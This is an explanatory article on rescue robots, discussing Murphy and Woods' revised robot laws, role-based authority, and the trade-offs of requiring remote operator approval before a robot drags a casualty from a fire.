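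Murphy explains in a post for CRASAR that they kept to three laws, as Asimov did, to make a literary point, and that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over. In her fieldwork with rescue robots, the worst problem was the poor fit between the robots and their users, rather than movement or sensing.

The new laws leave it largely to whoever sends the robot in to decide whether it may drag someone out of a fire. One existing professional standard is the first aiders' rule on moving injured people. A fire service would have to explain why it deployed a robot that couldn't follow that rule, or why its robot dragged people from safe places. Murphy and Woods also want robots to carry recorders so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

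The law about roles helps the robot resist people who try to talk it into hurting someone. An order from the fire officer in charge can count for more than a shout from a stranger, and the robot can ignore a hacker completely. The casualty also has a role, so their refusal counts for more than a bystander's would.

### Could a remote operator decide in time?

Handing control to a person may offer the benefits of an exception without trusting the robot to apply it, but only if the person can take over quickly. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to connect an operator, 20 for the operator to understand the scene and 10 to decide. At 10,000 parts per million of carbon monoxide, those 40 seconds are almost a fifth of the time before the gas incapacitates a casualty. If the robot arrives four minutes into a fire that will reach flashover at five, the handover leaves only 20 seconds, just enough to drag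 someone 10 metres at half a metre per second.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how sure the robot is. Suppose the operator can always tell whether there is a fire, and λ is zero. If the robot thinks a fire is 50 per cent likely, asking the operator is better than dragging at once as long as the delay adds less than about 7 percentage points to the chance that a person in a real fire dies. If the robot is 90 per cent sure, that limit falls to 0.8 of a point. A robot should therefore ask when the evidence is mixed, and start dragging when it can see flames.

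Real operators make mistakes. Murphy and Woods note that operators work through a poor interface with a time delay, often while tired or overloaded, and may not be paying full attention when something goes wrong. They compare a robot that has to wait for permission to an astronaut who must ask mission control before ducking. During a fire in a block of flats, an operator might also get calls from twenty robots at once, and the smoke that makes a robot unsure would hide the casualty from the operator too.

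The arrangement would be smoother if the robot called the operator as soon as it detected smoke, before a decision was needed. The operator could then watch the robot approach, question the casualty and find a hold. The robot also needs a procedure for a failed connection. Murphy and Woods complain that many robots lack a reliable routine for returning home when they lose the signal. A rescue robot's routine would have to include bringing the casualty, or the robot might let go of someone halfway down a burning corridor.

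The designer must also decide what the robot should do if the operator doesn't respond. If the robot needs approval before dragging someone, a lost connection leaves the person in the fire, whereas a robot that needs no approval but can be stopped by the operator can still carry on. Requiring approval suits the roadside case, where waiting is safe. When the robot has strong evidence of fire, it should start dragging the person unless the operator stops it.
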